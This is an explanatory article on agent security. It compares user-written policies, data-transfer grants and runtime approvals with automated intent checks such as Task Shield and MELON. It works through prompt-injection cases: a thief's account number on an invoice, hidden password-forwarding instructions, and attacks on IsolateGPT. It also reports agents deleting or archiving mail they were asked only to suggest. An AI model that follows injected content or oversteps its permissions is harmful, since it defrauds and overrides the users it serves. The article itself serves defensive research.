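# Human authorisation of AI agents compared with automated checks of user intent

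## What has to be authorised, and who can judge what the user wants

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a mailbox, a web browser, a file store or a payment service. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can send messages, delete files and move money on its user's behalf, so someone or something has to judge whether the user wants each action. Some designers leave this to the user, who writes rules in advance or approves actions as they come up. Others leave it to a language model, which compares each action with the task. The person or program that judges each action is called the intent aligner. It is an open question in agent security whether the user or a model does this better, and what the drawbacks of each are.

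Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, describe an agent as a loop. At step *t* the model *f* produces an action

*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ ),

where *p* is the user's request, *Tr*ₜ₋₁ the record of earlier actions and their results, and *M*ₜ whatever the agent has kept in memory from earlier sessions. Most actions are tool calls, which consist of the name of a tool and its arguments: pay 200 dollars to a given account, for example. The tool runs, its result joins the record, and the model chooses again. The user's request is thus only one of the things that shape the next action. Much of the rest may be text that other people wrote.

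### The plumber's invoice

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Find the plumber's invoice in my mail and pay it." The agent searches the mailbox, opens a message that seems to come from the plumber, and calls the payment tool with the amount and account number it finds there. Mail and bank are separately protected domains, each with its own data and permissions, so carrying these details from one to the other is a cross-domain data transfer. If a thief has put his own account number on an otherwise ordinary invoice, the payment would go to him.

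Researchers have used similar cases for some time. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of agent security, includes a banking task in which the agent must read a bill from a text file and pay it. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for security controls on agents, describes an office version in which an employee has an assistant process invoices, and a hidden instruction in one of them makes the assistant replace the vendor's bank account with the attacker's.

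Both are cases of prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions or false content in material the agent reads and so steers it away from what the user wants. Agents are inherently vulnerable to this because a language model takes in everything as text and, as Debenedetti and colleagues point out, has no formal way to tell instructions from data. Security engineers call this general pattern the confused deputy, in which a program uses its authority for someone who has none.

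The plumber's invoice is harder to catch than the office version because it contains no instruction. Filters that look for suspicious commands can do badly even when an attacker does write a telling sentence. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) reports a test of Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, on 8,400 emails. The emails were in pairs that shared the same professional text except for one clause, which in one version asserted some authority. The classifier scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A wrong digit in an account number gives anyone reading the text even less evidence.

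Asking the user to be more exact would help little, because a user who could dictate the account number would hardly need the agent to read the invoice. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sort requests by how much they leave open. In some, the user gives both the action and its details. In others, such as the request to pay the plumber's invoice, the user names the action and the agent reads the details from content. In the most open kind, the user tells the agent to follow whatever instructions the content contains, as in "do what the email asks". Attacks succeeded far more often on this last kind. Ma and colleagues add that most ordinary requests leave something open, since people delegate to avoid spelling things out. *ARGUS* (2026) calls requests that an agent cannot carry out from the prompt alone "context-dependent tasks", and criticises existing defences for still comparing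 each action with the prompt.

### Who can know what

Before the payment goes out, several things have to be true, and different parties are in a position to know them.

| Question about the payment | Who or what can settle it |
|---|---|
| Is this my plumber, and is this the price we agreed? | The user; a model only if the mail or its stored notes happen to record it |
| Do I want to pay now, or am I disputing the work? | The user |
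| Does the account number belong to the plumber? | Neither the user nor a model, by looking at the invoice |
| Is it the number on earlier invoices and payments? | Software, if such records exist |
| Is the amount within the limit I set, and have I already paid this invoice? | Software, given the limit and the payment history |

The third row matters most for the choice between users and models. Few people know their plumber's account number, so a user who sees it in an approval window sees the same digits the agent saw and has nothing to compare them with. *A2AS* recommends human confirmation for sensitive values such as bank accounts, but concedes in the same example that employees cannot be relied on to verify invoice details at scale. Confirmation helps only if the person checks the number with the plumber or against an old invoice.

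Comparing payment details with other records can reveal signs of fraud that inspecting the details alone cannot. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) includes a task in which an agent checks invoices against a vendor list and purchase orders and reports those that look fraudulent, including any with mismatched account numbers. In one trial in *ClawSafety* (2026), an agent compared changed payment details in an email with five other records. The five agreed with one another but not with the email, so the agent flagged likely fraud. Neither result required insight into anyone's intent, and a simple program with the same records could also have found the mismatch. There may be no such record for a plumber the user has never paid before.

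### Missed violations and false blocks

An intent aligner can make two kinds of error. A missed violation is an unwanted action that it allows, such as the payment to the thief. A false block is a wanted action that it refuses, such as a payment to the real plumber. An aligner can easily avoid one error by committing the other, so judging its performance requires figures for both.

An aligner also cannot avoid both by learning which actions are dangerous. In *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) examined all 45 attack goals in AgentDojo and in WASP, a similar test for web agents. For every goal, one of the researchers was able to construct a routine situation in which a user would ask for the same action. For example, changing the recipient of a recurring payment is an attack in the test, but a tenant would make the same change when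 the landlord switches banks. One person imagined these situations, so they don't show how often such innocent requests occur. They are enough to show that an aligner cannot identify an attack from the action alone and also needs information about who asked, and for what.

When a program judges actions by giving them a score, somebody has to choose the cutoff. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, explain that a cutoff set too low lets unwanted actions through, while one set too high makes the system ask the user so often that they learn to approve without reading. They would set the cutoff mainly by how reversible the action is. That seems right for the plumber, because a day's delay does little harm, while money sent to a thief may never be recovered.

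Refusals can also harm the user, even when they are correct. In their own example, an agent pays a holding deposit on a flat, the letting agency's agent then demands the user's complete bank history, and a security monitor rightly stops the process, so the user loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy.

Most benchmarks report the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Neither measures judgement alone. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggest that this is because weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection has worked. A low attack success rate can therefore result from a model's limited ability, and low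 utility may be unrelated to false blocks.

### What the user wants, what serves it, and what the user has permitted

The question "Is this what the user wants?" combines three questions. The first is what the user wants, which here is to pay the plumber what is owed, with unstated limits such as paying once and paying nobody else. The second is whether the action serves that wish. Paying the account on the invoice appears to, but does not. The third is whether the user has permitted the action. "Pay it" permits a payment, but it is much less clear that it permits the agent to move money out of a savings account first because the current account is short, even though that would serve the user's wish.

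An approval shows only that the user permitted an action. A user who clicks "allow" on a false invoice has permitted a payment he does not want.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with the opposite case, an action that does no damage but still lacks permission. Emily asks an agent to suggest which messages in her inbox she could archive or delete. It gives her the list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a few emails. The deleted emails were promotions, so she lost nothing important, but she had asked only for suggestions. Zhang and colleagues take their standard from the American law of agency, under which an agent acts on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control", so overstepping is a breach whether or not harm follows. They note that being technically able to delete a file is not the same as having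 permission to delete it. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 test runs. In a narrower comparison, on controlled pairs of tasks, they did so about as often where the action would do direct harm (17.9%) as where it would not (20.8%). A check that looks only for harm would miss the second group.

Automated checks often take up the middle question. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking each instruction and action by asking "Does this serve the intended tasks?", whereas earlier defences asked whether it was harmful. This test is well suited to catching a hidden command to forward the user's passwords, which has nothing to do with plumbing, but it is weak against the false invoice, because the user did ask for a payment and paying the invoice is one.

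Siu and colleagues make finer distinctions. They require four things at every step: an authorised source issued the command, the agent may pursue the overall objective, the action serves that objective, and the data may flow where the action sends it. If an agent told to buy groceries within a budget also buys an expensive blender, its objective is still permitted, but the action does not serve it. The plumber's invoice is a difficult case for this scheme as well. The payment meets all four conditions on what is visible at that moment: the user gave the order, paying the bill is the objective, the transfer looks like payment of the bill, and the bank needs the details from the mail. Only a fact from outside the invoice would show that the payment does not serve the objective.

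Bhatia and Neuman distinguish checking whether an action followed the rules from checking whether it did what the user wanted. One can confirm afterwards whether an agent stayed under budget or used only permitted tools. Intent is harder to check because nobody can observe the user's state of mind, and what users say later depends on how things turned out. If Emily finds that only promotions have gone, for example, she may well say that she doesn't mind. Bhatia and Neuman conclude that a system can only estimate intent and should not call it "verified". Their workshop paper supports this with an argument, not an experiment. The plumber's case does not require so strong a claim, since no one doubts that the user did not mean to pay a thief. For vaguer requests, the claim implies that any test of who judges intent better needs a substitute for the right answer, which the test's designer usually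 has to supply.

### Where the claim about users comes from

The claim that users are the better judges of what they want can be traced to a review published in February 2026. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 78 papers collected up to October 2025, of which 37 propose attacks and 41 propose defences. It describes the defences as sharing the aim of keeping the agent's actions in line with the user's intent, and sorts them by how they establish that intent. Fifteen of the 41 rely on language models. Nine or ten rely on people; the review gives both figures without explaining the difference. In the designs that rely on people, users write policies before the agent starts or approve each transfer of data between isolated domains, such as from mail to bank. The review says of these designs that "human users themselves are seen as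 better intent aligners than LLMs".

Because its verb is "seen", the sentence describes what a group of designers assumed when they built their systems. Wang and colleagues did not compare the errors users and models made on the same decisions, and their own benchmark, which ran automated defences on a single model, reports no human participants. Their reason is that language models are unreliable at the job. That may be so, but it does not follow that users are reliable. If the counts were taken as evidence, they would favour the models by fifteen to nine or ten.

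The categories behind these numbers also overlap. The review lists one design, by Tsai and Bagdasarian, both among those where a language model writes the policy and among those that require the user to write it.

The review qualifies its most quotable sentence. It leaves open how far users will accept interruptions to the agent's work and how able they are to take part, for instance by writing a good policy. An appendix says that human involvement can guarantee security "under the assumption that human users do not make mistakes", but it also describes two mistakes that users make. Some tell the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contains, which gives their authority to whoever wrote the document. Others write requests so vague that no check can recover what they meant.

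Three months later, part of the same group went beyond description and argued that human participation is the more fundamental of the two approaches, because people are "the only available ground-truth oracle" for their own goals. Their paper, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), repeats the counts, now as 15 and "9–10", and adds a survey of 21 products. They also think that current ways of involving users work badly. Their case consists of argument and counts of what others have built, and they say in the limitations section that they have not yet conducted user studies.

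## How users authorise agents: written policies, data-transfer grants and approvals

Users can authorise an agent's actions in advance, by writing rules about what it may do, or while it works, by answering its requests for permission. Some requests are to pass information from one app to another, and others are to take a single action, such as making a payment. Many systems combine these methods, but each requires a different decision from the user, who may be able to make some of these decisions but not others.

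### Written policies

A policy is a set of rules about which tool calls the agent may make. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a language for such rules and a program that checks every tool call against them. A rule has the form

*effect* *tool* when { *conditions* }, fallback *response*

The effect of a Progent rule is either "allow" or "forbid". Its conditions apply to the call's arguments and can compare numbers, look up a value in a list or match text against a pattern. If the rule blocks a call, Progent carries out the fallback instead.

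Suppose the user has paid this plumber before and expects a bill of about 200 dollars. A policy for the task could read:

```
allow  search_emails  when { sender == "office@plumber.example" }
forbid send_money     when { amount > 300 }, fallback request user inspection
allow  send_money     when { recipient == "PLUMBER_ACCOUNT" }
```

The user would put the account number from the last bill in place of PLUMBER_ACCOUNT.

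When the agent tries to pay, Progent selects the rules for the payment tool and checks the call's arguments against their conditions, testing forbid rules before allow rules. The first rule whose conditions hold determines the outcome. If none holds, or if no rule covers the tool, Progent blocks the call. The check uses no language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result. Under the sample policy, a payment of 450 dollars to the plumber triggers the forbid rule, and the user decides. A payment of 200 dollars to the thief triggers neither payment rule, so Progent blocks it.

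After refusing a call, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return an error message to the agent. Shi and colleagues use the error message by default. It contains the reason for the refusal and an instruction to continue the task with other tools or arguments. Only a forbid rule can trigger its own fallback, and a call that no rule allows gets the default one. The agent would therefore get an error message about the blocked payment to the thief, and the user would not be asked. A user who wants to be asked about unfamiliar accounts has to add a rule that forbids payments to anyone but the plumber and names user inspection as the fallback. This rule is easy to overlook, and the sample policy above omits it.

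The sample policy stops the thief only because the user already had the right account number. If the user were paying a new plumber, they would have to leave the recipient unspecified, and a thief who asked for 200 dollars would get the money.

Shi and colleagues consider it impractical to write a policy by hand for every task and every step. In their design, a language model writes the first version from the user's request and the list of available tools, then revises it as the agent learns more. People can still write generic policies that apply to every task. An organisation, a developer and a user may each contribute some, in a fixed order of priority. Progent applies these before the model's rules, so a user's generic policy against payments above 300 dollars would override anything the model wrote for the plumber.

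Letting a model revise the policy creates a risk, because the model reads the same untrusted mail as the agent, and an attacker could persuade it to grant more. Progent limits this in two steps. The model first decides whether a revision might be necessary, knowing which call the agent made but not what came back. If so, it drafts a new policy with the result in view, and a solver for logical formulas compares the draft with the policy in force. Write *A*(*P*) for the set of tool calls that a policy *P* allows. If

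*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

the new policy *P*′ allows nothing that *P* did not, and Progent applies it at once. Otherwise the draft would permit at least one new call. Shi and colleagues call this an expansion, and it takes effect only after approval. A person can give the approval, but Progent also has settings that accept or refuse every expansion automatically, or that are more lenient for some tools than for others. Between approvals the set of permitted calls can only shrink. On AgentDojo, where Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, only 6% of policy updates were expansions. That suggests few interruptions, although a share of updates does not tell us how many requests a user would see in a day.

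This guarantee does not stop the false invoice. The model may begin with a rule that allows payments to anyone, because the request mentions a payment but no account. Once the agent has read the invoice, the model would tighten the rule to the account number printed there. Shi and colleagues give a similar example, in which the model first allows Slack messages to anyone and then, after the agent has looked up the user's name on Slack, only to that name. The tightened payment rule would allow payments only to the thief, and nobody has to approve it because it removes permissions. Alternatively, the model may begin with a rule that only allows reading mail. Adding a payment rule is then an expansion, which a person may have to approve, but the only account number available is the one from the invoice.

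The solver works correctly in both cases. It compares sets of permitted calls and does not consider who owns an account. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, and the false invoice appears to be one such attack. They also concede that users can undo the protection by approving an expansion they should have refused or by giving an ambiguous task.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of what seems to be an earlier version of Progent, in which people wrote the rules, with the option of having a model draft them. The paper argues that the guarantees depend heavily on whether the rules are correct and complete, and that writing them by hand is error-prone. Having a model write the rules saves the user effort, but the guarantees still depend on them, and the model can make mistakes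 too.

### Grants for moving data between apps

When a task involves several apps, a system can ask the user about moving data between them. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) built such a system, *IsolateGPT*. They assume that any installed app may be malicious or may read malicious content, so each app runs in its own compartment, called a spoke, with a separate process, language model and memory. Spokes cannot communicate directly, and a central program, the hub, carries all messages between them. The hub uses a language model to plan which apps a request needs, but ordinary code passes the messages, so a cleverly worded email cannot change how they are passed.

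In the plumber's case, suppose the hub gives the job to the bank app, with the mail app as the likely helper. The bank app first asks the hub for help with reading mail, and the user must consent. The hub returns the formats for the request and the reply. The bank app then asks for the plumber's latest invoice, and the hub forwards the request once the user consents again. The mail app finds the invoice and sends back the amount and the account number, which the hub delivers only after the user consents a third time. IsolateGPT also requires consent before the bank app pays, because a payment is hard to reverse. Paying one invoice can therefore involve four requests for consent, and the hub may make more if it needs to share data from earlier conversations.

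Wu and colleagues rely on users here because they knew of no reliable way to detect malicious instructions in ordinary language automatically. They try to reduce the user's work. The hub compares each request for help with the plan it made from the user's own words before any app had run, and the permission window warns the user if the request is unexpected. The hub and the spokes also discard messages in the wrong format. Wu and colleagues suggest that spokes could check simple values, such as dates and whole numbers, without involving the user.

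IsolateGPT also lets users save an answer so that it doesn't have to ask again, and set how long that answer lasts. Michael and Roesner (2026) compare these choices to the permission menus on a phone, with options such as "Always", "Once" and "Never". Their paper, *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveys 21 proposals that give individual users a say over an agent's permissions.

Grants of this kind help against a different attack on the same task. If the plumber's email contained a hidden command to fetch documents from the user's cloud drive, the request would not match the hub's plan. The user would see a warning about an app unrelated to plumbing and could refuse with some confidence. Wu and colleagues aim to keep the damage from spreading to other apps, and do not claim to stop an email from misleading the mail app itself.

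The false invoice causes no such mismatch. The hub treats the transfer of payment details from the mail app to the bank app as expected, so no warning appears, and the account number has the right format. The user has to decide whether the bank may have the details from the invoice, and the right answer is yes. If the user chooses "Always", the details from the next false invoice will reach the bank app without a question about the transfer, and the user will be asked to consent only to the payment itself.

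*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes other gaps. In one of its attacks on IsolateGPT, a user compares fares from two ride-hailing apps, and one app hides an instruction in its reply. The hub's model follows the instruction and reports an inflated fare for the competitor. In another, an app's description tells the planning model to leave the competitor out, and the user never learns that there was a second fare. It is hard to see what question to the user would have prevented either attack, because the first used a reply that the user had asked for, and the second kept the competitor out of the plan, so there was no step involving it to ask about.

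ACE, which Li and colleagues propose instead, also isolates apps but does not ask the user about each transfer. They consider IsolateGPT's reliance on the user a weakness, because repeated questions tire people in tasks with many steps. ACE's planner receives only the user's request and writes a short program with placeholders for apps, such as one that loads a document and one that summarises text. A second component fills the placeholders with installed apps. Before anything runs, ACE checks the completed plan against the user's specified limits on information flow and automatically rejects any version that breaks them. This is a form of information-flow control, in which a system labels data by source or sensitivity and restricts where labelled data may go.

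Michael and Roesner's classification supports this reading of ACE. They list only three of their 21 systems, including IsolateGPT but not ACE, as relying on the user to spot violations as they arise. They also find that users of systems like ACE have less control than the phrase "user-specified" suggests, since they often label their own request but not the outside data or the tools.

For the invoice, ACE would fix its plan before reading any mail. The plan would be to find the invoice, extract the amount and the account number, and pay. A hidden command could not add a step that forwards the user's passwords. But the plan has to take the account number from the mail, where a thief could have put a false one. Limits that let data from mail reach the bank would allow a payment to the thief, while limits that block this data would also prevent payment to the plumber. CaMeL, another design from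 2025, has the same difficulty. Shi and colleagues describe it as taking both the steps and the routes of data from the user's request, so that untrusted content cannot change them. According to Michael and Roesner, CaMeL's policies are part of its architecture, and nobody has yet extended it to permissions that differ from user to user.

### Approval of single actions

In runtime approval, the agent pauses before an action and the user allows or refuses it. In a paper on agents and human interaction, Wang and colleagues found at least one such mechanism in 15 products but in only five academic papers. The designs differ most in what triggers a request. Some products ask before every command or every call to an outside service. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can run commands inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and ask only when a command would reach outside it.

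Michael and Roesner distinguish systems in which the user decides whether an action is a violation from those in which a program detects a violation and then refers it to the user. IsolateGPT's consent windows are of the first kind. Progent's user inspection is of the second, because the user is shown only payments that a rule has forbidden. A user who sees every action may catch what a program would miss, but has to review everything. When a program selects which actions to show, the user has less to review, but a mistake in the rules can keep an unwanted action out of sight. For example, if the rules allow any recipient and set a limit of 300 dollars, the user would never be shown a payment of 200 dollars to the thief.

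Two other systems in the survey, GAAP and Prudentia, differ in whether they reuse a user's decision. GAAP adds the decision to its policy and applies it to later requests. Prudentia, which builds on earlier work on information-flow control, lets users override the default policy but asks them again for every request. GAAP's method means fewer questions, but it is suitable only if the user meant the first answer to apply generally. Someone who lets mail data reach the bank for one plumber's bill has not clearly agreed to it for every future bill.

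Users can sometimes do more than approve or refuse an action. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, lets developers offer a third choice, in which the user edits the action's details before approving it. A user with an old bill could replace the thief's account number with the plumber's and pay him, whereas refusing the payment would protect the money but leave the bill unpaid. Other products let users comment on a plan so that the agent can revise it.

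Wang and colleagues also compare designs by how much information the approval window shows. A user approving a payment to his plumber can't tell from an account number alone whether the account is the right one, but a note that he has never paid it before would give him a reason to phone the plumber.

### How the methods compare

| | Written policy, as in Progent | Transfer grant, as in IsolateGPT | Runtime approval |
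|---|---|---|---|
| When does the user decide? | Before the task, and again if a revised policy would allow more | When one app needs another's help or data | Just before an action |
| How many decisions? | One set of rules per task or for all tasks, plus any expansions | Up to three per exchange between apps, fewer with stored answers | One for each action that triggers a request |
| What must the user understand? | The tools, their arguments and which values are acceptable | Which apps need which data for the task | What this action will do, with these details |
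| Is enforcement deterministic? | Yes, though a model may have written the rules | Yes, once the user has answered | Yes, if ordinary code holds the action until the user answers |

Written policies require the fewest questions to the user but the most foresight. To write a good policy for paying the plumber, the user must think of the account number, the limit and the chance of paying twice before seeing the invoice. With runtime approval, the user decides on a concrete payment, which is easier to picture, but has to decide again for the next one, and people who face many requests may stop reading them. Data-transfer grants are less demanding than policies, since most people can say whether their bank needs something from their mail. However, this is a coarser judgement, and the user makes it without examining the contents of the message.

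Authorisation also takes time. Wu and colleagues measured a performance overhead below 30% for about three-quarters of their test queries. Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 defences and noted that methods involving people add delay.

The deterministic enforcement in the last row of the table covers only the last part of the process that leads from a user's wish to a blocked or permitted action. Michael and Roesner divide this process into three stages. First, the user expresses a choice, which may be a sentence in plain English, a selection from a menu, a label on data or a formal rule. The system then derives an internal policy from that choice and finally enforces that policy.

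Twelve of the 21 systems enforce their policies deterministically. The systems vary more in how they derive those policies. Nine can use the user's choice as given. In four, a language model translates an explicit instruction into an internal policy, and in seven a model predicts the policy from the request or other context. (One system offers all three routes, and another derives no policy.) If a user writes "never pay anyone new without asking me" and the model translates "new" as "not in the address book", the program will enforce the wrong rule. It could then pay a thief without asking, because someone who once emailed the user might be in the address book.

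IsolateGPT is a simple case in this scheme because the user picks from a menu, the system stores the choice unchanged, and ordinary code applies it. Michael and Roesner, citing an August 2025 version of the Progent paper, place Progent among the systems that use the user's policy exactly as written. That classification fits rules that people write themselves. When a model writes the policy from the user's request, as in Shi and colleagues' current design for Progent, the way the policy is derived looks more like what Michael and Roesner call "AI-predicted". ACE uses the user's labels as given, but Michael and Roesner do not count its enforcement as deterministic, because a language model generates new code for each request. ACE's developers, Li and colleagues, would presumably answer that fixed checks constrain this code before it runs.

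The scheme also helps to place the design by Tsai and Bagdasarian, which the review of 41 defences lists in two categories. Michael and Roesner find no place in it for the user to state a policy, and classify it as a design where a model predicts the policy from context. On that reading, the model is the intent aligner. A model is also the intent aligner in Progent when it writes the rules and nobody reviews them, even if the program then applies them strictly. Counts of how many designs "rely on users" depend on which of the three stages the person counting considers.

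Users may also change their minds, but only six of the 21 proposals clearly let them alter or withdraw a permission after giving it. IsolateGPT allows this only between sessions, so a user who chose "Always" for transfers from mail to the bank, and then read about invoice fraud, might have to end the session to withdraw that permission. Two other proposals adjust their policies to the user's past answers, with no way to prevent or reverse the adjustment.

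### Whether the agent does what the user approved

An approval protects the user only if the system carries out the action shown on the screen. The screen may leave out important details. If a window reads "Pay the plumber's invoice?" but doesn't show the account number, the payment may go to any account, and even a user who has the right number can't compare the two. The action can also change after the user has agreed to it. The agent may alter the call, or may repeat it after a network error and pay twice.

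Lecture slides from UT Austin on authorisation describe asking for approval of a complete and exact proposal. In their example, an agent is about to publish a make-up quiz. The proposal lists the course, the quiz, the students who may take it, and the opening and closing times. It also requires that nobody has attempted the quiz and that it is still unpublished, and it includes a digital fingerprint of the questions, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The program computes a similar fingerprint of the whole proposal and requires the approval to match it. A teacher cannot judge the questions from their fingerprint, so it is useful only to someone who has read them.

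*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design for agents in companies that stops an agent from changing an action while approval is pending. When the system requests approval, it saves the whole call, including the tool, its arguments and an assessment of the risk. The agent can do other work while it waits. If the approver agrees, the system runs the saved copy. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the reason and can pass it on to the user.

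Saving the call fixes what the agent will do, but circumstances may change before the agent acts. If the user pays the plumber by phone while the request is pending, the saved call still matches exactly what he approved, but running it would pay the bill again. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) therefore ties an approval to the circumstances in which it was given and to a single use. Its system, EffectMatch, starts with a list of the objects the agent may affect, the changes it may make and everything that must stay the same. Once the user or an application policy has confirmed the list, EffectMatch checks the agent's actions against it. For a request to cancel the unshipped items in an order, business rules determine which items qualify and the amount and method of the refund, while the shipped items must remain untouched.

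A list for paying the plumber could permit one payment of 200 dollars from the current account if the invoice is still unpaid, and require the savings account to stay unchanged. A second attempt to pay would fail because the agent had already used its permission. The list would also settle whether "pay it" lets the agent move savings to cover the bill, if its writer had thought of that case. In the experiments on independent approval in *Beyond Approved Actions*, people wrote the task specifications by hand.

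## How automated checks judge whether an action fits the user's task

Writing rules and approving actions take up the user's time. Automated checks try to avoid this by inferring what the user wants from the request they have already typed. Some ask a language model whether an action fits the request. Others rerun the agent without the request, trace where the details of an action came from, or turn the request into a set of permitted actions before the agent starts. These designs differ most in what the model reads. A model that reads the plumber's email can take the invoice into account, but it could be misled if a thief wrote the email.

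### Asking a model whether an action helps

Task Shield is a task-alignment system that inspects every message between the user, the agent and the tools to check whether each step serves the user's request. In *The Task Shield*, Jia and colleagues describe three steps.

Task Shield first uses a language model to list the instructions in each message. The model is prompted to include instructions nested inside others and to rewrite questions as commands. Task Shield then treats the user's instructions as goals and checks everything else against them, including instructions in the agent's plans and in tool results, and the tool calls themselves.

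Next, the model scores each of these items against each goal. An item that directly helps to achieve the goal scores 1, a reasonable intermediate step scores something between 0 and 1, and an item that contributes nothing scores 0. If the user wants to book a meeting room, for example, looking up which rooms are free scores high, although it books nothing. Task Shield adds up the scores. If *c*ᵢⱼ is the score of item *i* against goal *j*, the total is

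*C*ᵢ = Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ,

and Task Shield flags the item if *C*ᵢ ≤ ε. The main text of the paper sets the cutoff at 0, while the algorithm in the appendix leaves ε open. With a cutoff of 0, a faintly positive score against a single goal is enough to pass, so the rule catches only items that the model considers entirely unrelated to the request.

When Task Shield flags a tool call, it stops the call, explains the problem to the agent and reminds it of the user's goals. The agent can then try again. If Task Shield flags an instruction in a tool result, the agent still receives the whole result, but with a warning.

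This method can catch instructions that filters for dangerous commands would miss. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to prepare the carbonara on a menu, and the menu's footer contains an instruction for the agent to provide recipes and costs for every dish. The instruction is not obviously harmful, but the user did not ask for that information.

For the request "Find the plumber's invoice in my mail and pay it", the model might extract two goals, finding the invoice and paying it. The scores below are illustrative and based on the scoring instructions in Task Shield's prompts.

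| Item | Score for "find the invoice" | Score for "pay the invoice" | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call to search the mailbox for the invoice | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Allowed |
| Hidden instruction in the email to forward the user's passwords | 0 | 0 | 0 | Flagged |
| Line on the invoice asking for 200 dollars to a given account | 0 | 1 | 1 | Allowed |
| Tool call to pay 200 dollars to that account | 0 | 1 | 1 | Allowed |

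The last two rows would be the same whether the account belonged to the plumber or to the thief. Task Shield's prompt does instruct the model to examine a call's arguments and to give a score of 0 if they don't fit the task. Jia and colleagues give the example of an agent that should email Alice but addresses the message to Bob. The model can detect that mistake because the user named Alice. The user with the plumber's invoice did not name an account, so the thief's number doesn't conflict with the request. The prompt also includes a warning that information from tools may be untrustworthy, but a model that rejected the thief's number for that reason would also have to reject the plumber's.

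To score an item, the judging model reads much of the conversation, including tool outputs, so an attacker's text can reach it as well as the agent. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the same model played both roles, so text that deceived one might well deceive the other. With GPT-4o as the agent, Task Shield cut the success rate of existing attacks on AgentDojo from 47.69% to 2.07%. But Jia and colleagues concede that it may be vulnerable to adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence.

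The prompt includes an instruction to use the conversation to fill gaps in vague requests. If a user says "Complete my to-do list tasks" and the list contains an electricity bill and some groceries, Jia and colleagues treat both as part of the request. That is sensible if the user wrote the list, but if other people can edit it, whatever they add will also seem to serve the user's goal.

### Running the agent again without the request

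*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent would take the same action without the user's request, rather than asking a model about intent. If it would, the agent is probably following somebody else's instructions. The test is based on the observation that after a successful attack, the agent's next action depends mostly on the planted text and hardly at all on the user's request.

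MELON therefore runs the agent twice at each step. One run is normal. In the other, MELON replaces the user's request with a neutral one, which asks the agent to summarise the contents of a file and follow any instructions in it. The "file" contains everything the tools have returned so far. MELON then compares the tool calls from the two runs by turning each into a short description and measuring how similar the descriptions are in meaning. Let *C* be the calls that the agent is about to make in the normal run, and *H* all the calls that the masked run has produced so far. MELON raises an alarm and ends the task if

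sim(*c*, *h*) > θ for some *c* in *C* and some *h* in *H*.

Zhu and colleagues set θ at 0.8. MELON compares the recipient and amount for payments, but only the recipients for emails. It keeps the earlier calls in *H* because the agent may do part of the user's task before the attacker's in the normal run, while in the masked run it goes straight to the attacker's. MELON excludes the agent's written replies from the comparison because the agent can make the same payment in both runs and describe it differently. When Zhu and colleagues included the replies, the success rate of one attack rose from 0.95% to 17.33%.

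Both runs include the attacker's text, and the masked run needs it because MELON detects attacks through the tool calls they trigger there. MELON can therefore miss an attack that doesn't require a tool call. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed, and 48 of them aimed to influence what the agent told the user, for instance by getting it to recommend an expensive purchase.

MELON can also flag legitimate payments. In one test, a user asks the agent to pay a bill for a rental car, and the bill contains instructions to transfer money to a given account. When MELON runs the agent again with the user's request hidden, the agent still follows the instructions in the bill. The two payments match, so MELON raises an alarm, although the bill is genuine. Zhu and colleagues count this as a false positive but defend the alarm because the user had asked the agent to carry out unverified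 instructions from outside. They defend all nine false positives among AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks on the same grounds (the breakdown in their appendix adds up to eight).

The defence has some merit, since a false bill would look the same. But a user whose bills kept setting off the alarm would have to pay them without the agent. The alarm also depends on how the sender words the bill. If an invoice listed the total and the account number without asking anyone to pay, the masked run would have no instruction to follow, and MELON would probably allow the payment, whoever owned the account.

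MELON also raises an alarm when a user tells the agent to do everything on a to-do list, so it could block a legitimate task. Task Shield would accept the request and everything on the list, which means it could miss a violation. Neither design checks who wrote the list.

The full title of the paper calls the defence "provable". The proof concerns an extended version that uses *n* different neutral requests and averages the similarity scores. If a harmless action has an expected score μ below the cutoff τ, the probability of a false alarm is at most

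exp(−2*n*(τ − μ)²).

A similar formula puts an upper limit on the probability of missing an attack. With μ = 0.3, τ = 0.5 and 100 neutral requests, the limit is about 0.0003 (the paper prints 0.00018). The formula assumes that the runs are independent, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same text each time. It also doesn't prevent a false alarm on the rental bill, where μ is probably close to 1 because the agent will find the instruction to pay under almost any neutral request. More runs would only make that false alarm more certain, and they would add to the number of model calls, which even a single masked run roughly doubles.

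### Tracing where the details came from

In the plumber's case, the user decided to pay, but the account number came from an email. *AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) records such links between an action and its sources, and applies fixed rules to them.

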